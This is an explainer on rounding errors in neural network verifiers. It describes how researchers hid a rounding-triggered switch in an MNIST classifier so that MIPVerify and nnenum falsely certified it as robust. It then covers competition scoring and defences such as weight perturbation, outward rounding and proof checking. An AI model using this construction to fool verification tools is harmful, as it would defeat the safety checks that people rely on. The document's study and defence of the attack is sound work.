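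In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed that rounding error can make a complete verifier give a wrong answer. They built a network with one input between 0 and 1, in which one neuron computes ωB − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight and B equals 1 for inputs up to 0.5. For those inputs the neuron's value should be 1, and the network gets 1 when it runs because it adds the bias last. If a solver adds the 1 to −ω first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. They tried 8,500 combinations of parameters, with ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. MIPVerify failed every time to find that the network could output the second class, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

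They then hid this switch in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network's answer moves to the next digit. Every test image can be changed to trigger the switch within the permitted distance of 0.1, so the true error rate is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

Zombori and colleagues also ran nnenum, using its public code without tuning. It did not wrongly return "safe" for the simple network, but it did after they added a neuron that restricted the switch to inputs between 0.475 and 0.5. On the MNIST classifier with the hidden switch, with a limit of one minute per image, it wrongly returned "safe" for 180 of 980 images and "unknown" for the other 800. Zombori and colleagues call these measurements preliminary and do not identify the step that failed. The size of ω is a likely explanation. With ω = 10¹⁷, a change of 10⁻¹⁶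 in the input can change the neuron's value by about 30, so the limit on the spread of errors no longer helps.

Ordinary trained networks seem far less sensitive. When Zombori and colleagues changed every weight of the original classifier by a random relative amount of up to 10⁻⁶, MIPVerify's verdict stayed the same for every test image. On ACAS Xu, Bak and colleagues found that all the tools they compared agreed on which cases were safe and unsafe. NNV and nnenum found the same number of stars on property 9, which suggests that few ranges ended close enough to zero for rounding to matter. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence, since two programs can share a mistake. These results support trusting an "exact" verdict on a network from a cooperative source, but not on one that someone may have built to deceive the verifier.

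### How the competition handles numerical errors

In VNN-COMP 2024, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If tools give different answers, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample.

The organisers ran each submitted input through onnxruntime, a standard program for executing networks, and ignored the output the tool had reported. A rounding difference between the tool and onnxruntime therefore did not count against the tool unless it changed the verdict. The organisers' report also includes an alternative ranking that penalises missing or incorrect outputs.

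This procedure reliably catches false violations, but it catches a false "safe" only if another tool finds a counterexample. The choice of cases can make that less likely. For example, the vision transformer benchmark leaves out cases where a standard attack finds a counterexample, and its proposers warn that it may therefore not reveal soundness problems.

### Remedies and what they cost

Running the network on every reported counterexample takes almost no time, but it cannot check "safe" verdicts, which need protection against errors that hide a violation. One option is to add a margin, so that the program splits a star even when its range stops just short of zero and requires some distance between the outputs and the unsafe region. This creates some extra thin stars and leaves a few cases undecided. Jia and Rinard object that a margin chosen by feel guarantees nothing, because the network's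 designer can enlarge the errors. A margin is sound only if it is based on a proven bound on the error, for example one derived from the row sums of the weights.

Zombori and colleagues defend against the attack by changing the weights slightly at random before verification. Relative changes of up to 10⁻⁹ left the classifier's accuracy the same. The hidden switch stopped working in about half of the networks, and in the rest, verification revealed it for 98.3% of the test images. This defence takes little computation, but it only counters this attack.

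Outward rounding is more general, and it does not require a new LP solver. Jia and Rinard point to conservative bounds, which Neumaier and Shcherbina described in 2004. For a star, the idea works as follows. Let λ be a list of nonnegative weights, one for each row of the predicate. Every α in the star satisfies λ(Cα − d) ≤ 0, so

V_i α ≥ (V_i + λC)α − λd ≥ Σ_j min(r_j l_j, r_j u_j) − λd, where r = V_i + λC

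and l and u are the sides of the box behind the outer zonotope. This lower bound holds for any nonnegative λ. The solver can therefore work as inexactly as it likes, and only the final sum needs outward rounding. A simplex solver produces suitable weights together with the optimum. With 50 constraints and five predicate variables, the check takes about 300 multiplications.

If the right-hand side of the same formula is positive with V_i = 0, this proves that the piece is empty. For the (−, −, +) star of the four-neuron example, the ideal weights for the three added constraints are all 1. If the solver returns 1, 1 and 0.9999999 instead, the right-hand side over the original box is 0.49999975, so the proof still works.

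A program could save these weights, and a small independent checker could repeat the sums without trusting the solver. For property 9 and network 3-3, the weights for the final safety checks alone would take about 135 MB if each of the 338,600 stars had 50 constraints. The proof would also need weights for every neuron that an LP found to be stable.

These checks prove facts about the stored star, whose centre and basis matrix contain rounding errors. Rational arithmetic would remove those errors. The affine map would be manageable because multiplying by single-precision weights and adding 50 terms lengthens the numbers by roughly 30 binary digits per layer, or more if the weights differ greatly in size. Exact LPs would take much longer. Jia and Rinard expect exact mixed-integer solvers to be too slow for neural networks. They also note that the results would apply only to a network that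 also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

A guarantee for the deployed program has to account for that program's rounding. PyRAT, which its developers say maintains floating-point soundness, came second in 2024, so a tool can have this protection and still be competitive. But bounds computed for one order of operations may not hold for another. Slides by Continental (2026), a car parts manufacturer, describe a verifier that accounts for different orders of addition and can bound the errors behind such hidden switches. The developers had not yet published this work in February 2026. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

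Software verifiers can instead analyse the network's code directly, including its floating-point operations. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), these verifiers do not scale well to large networks, and earlier studies found that they gave many incorrect results.

Jia and Rinard also suggest changing the network. If all weights are multiples of one fixed step, all activations are multiples of another, and the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, then rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product removes the error. The verifier and the running network then compute the same numbers, but developers have to train the network under this restriction.
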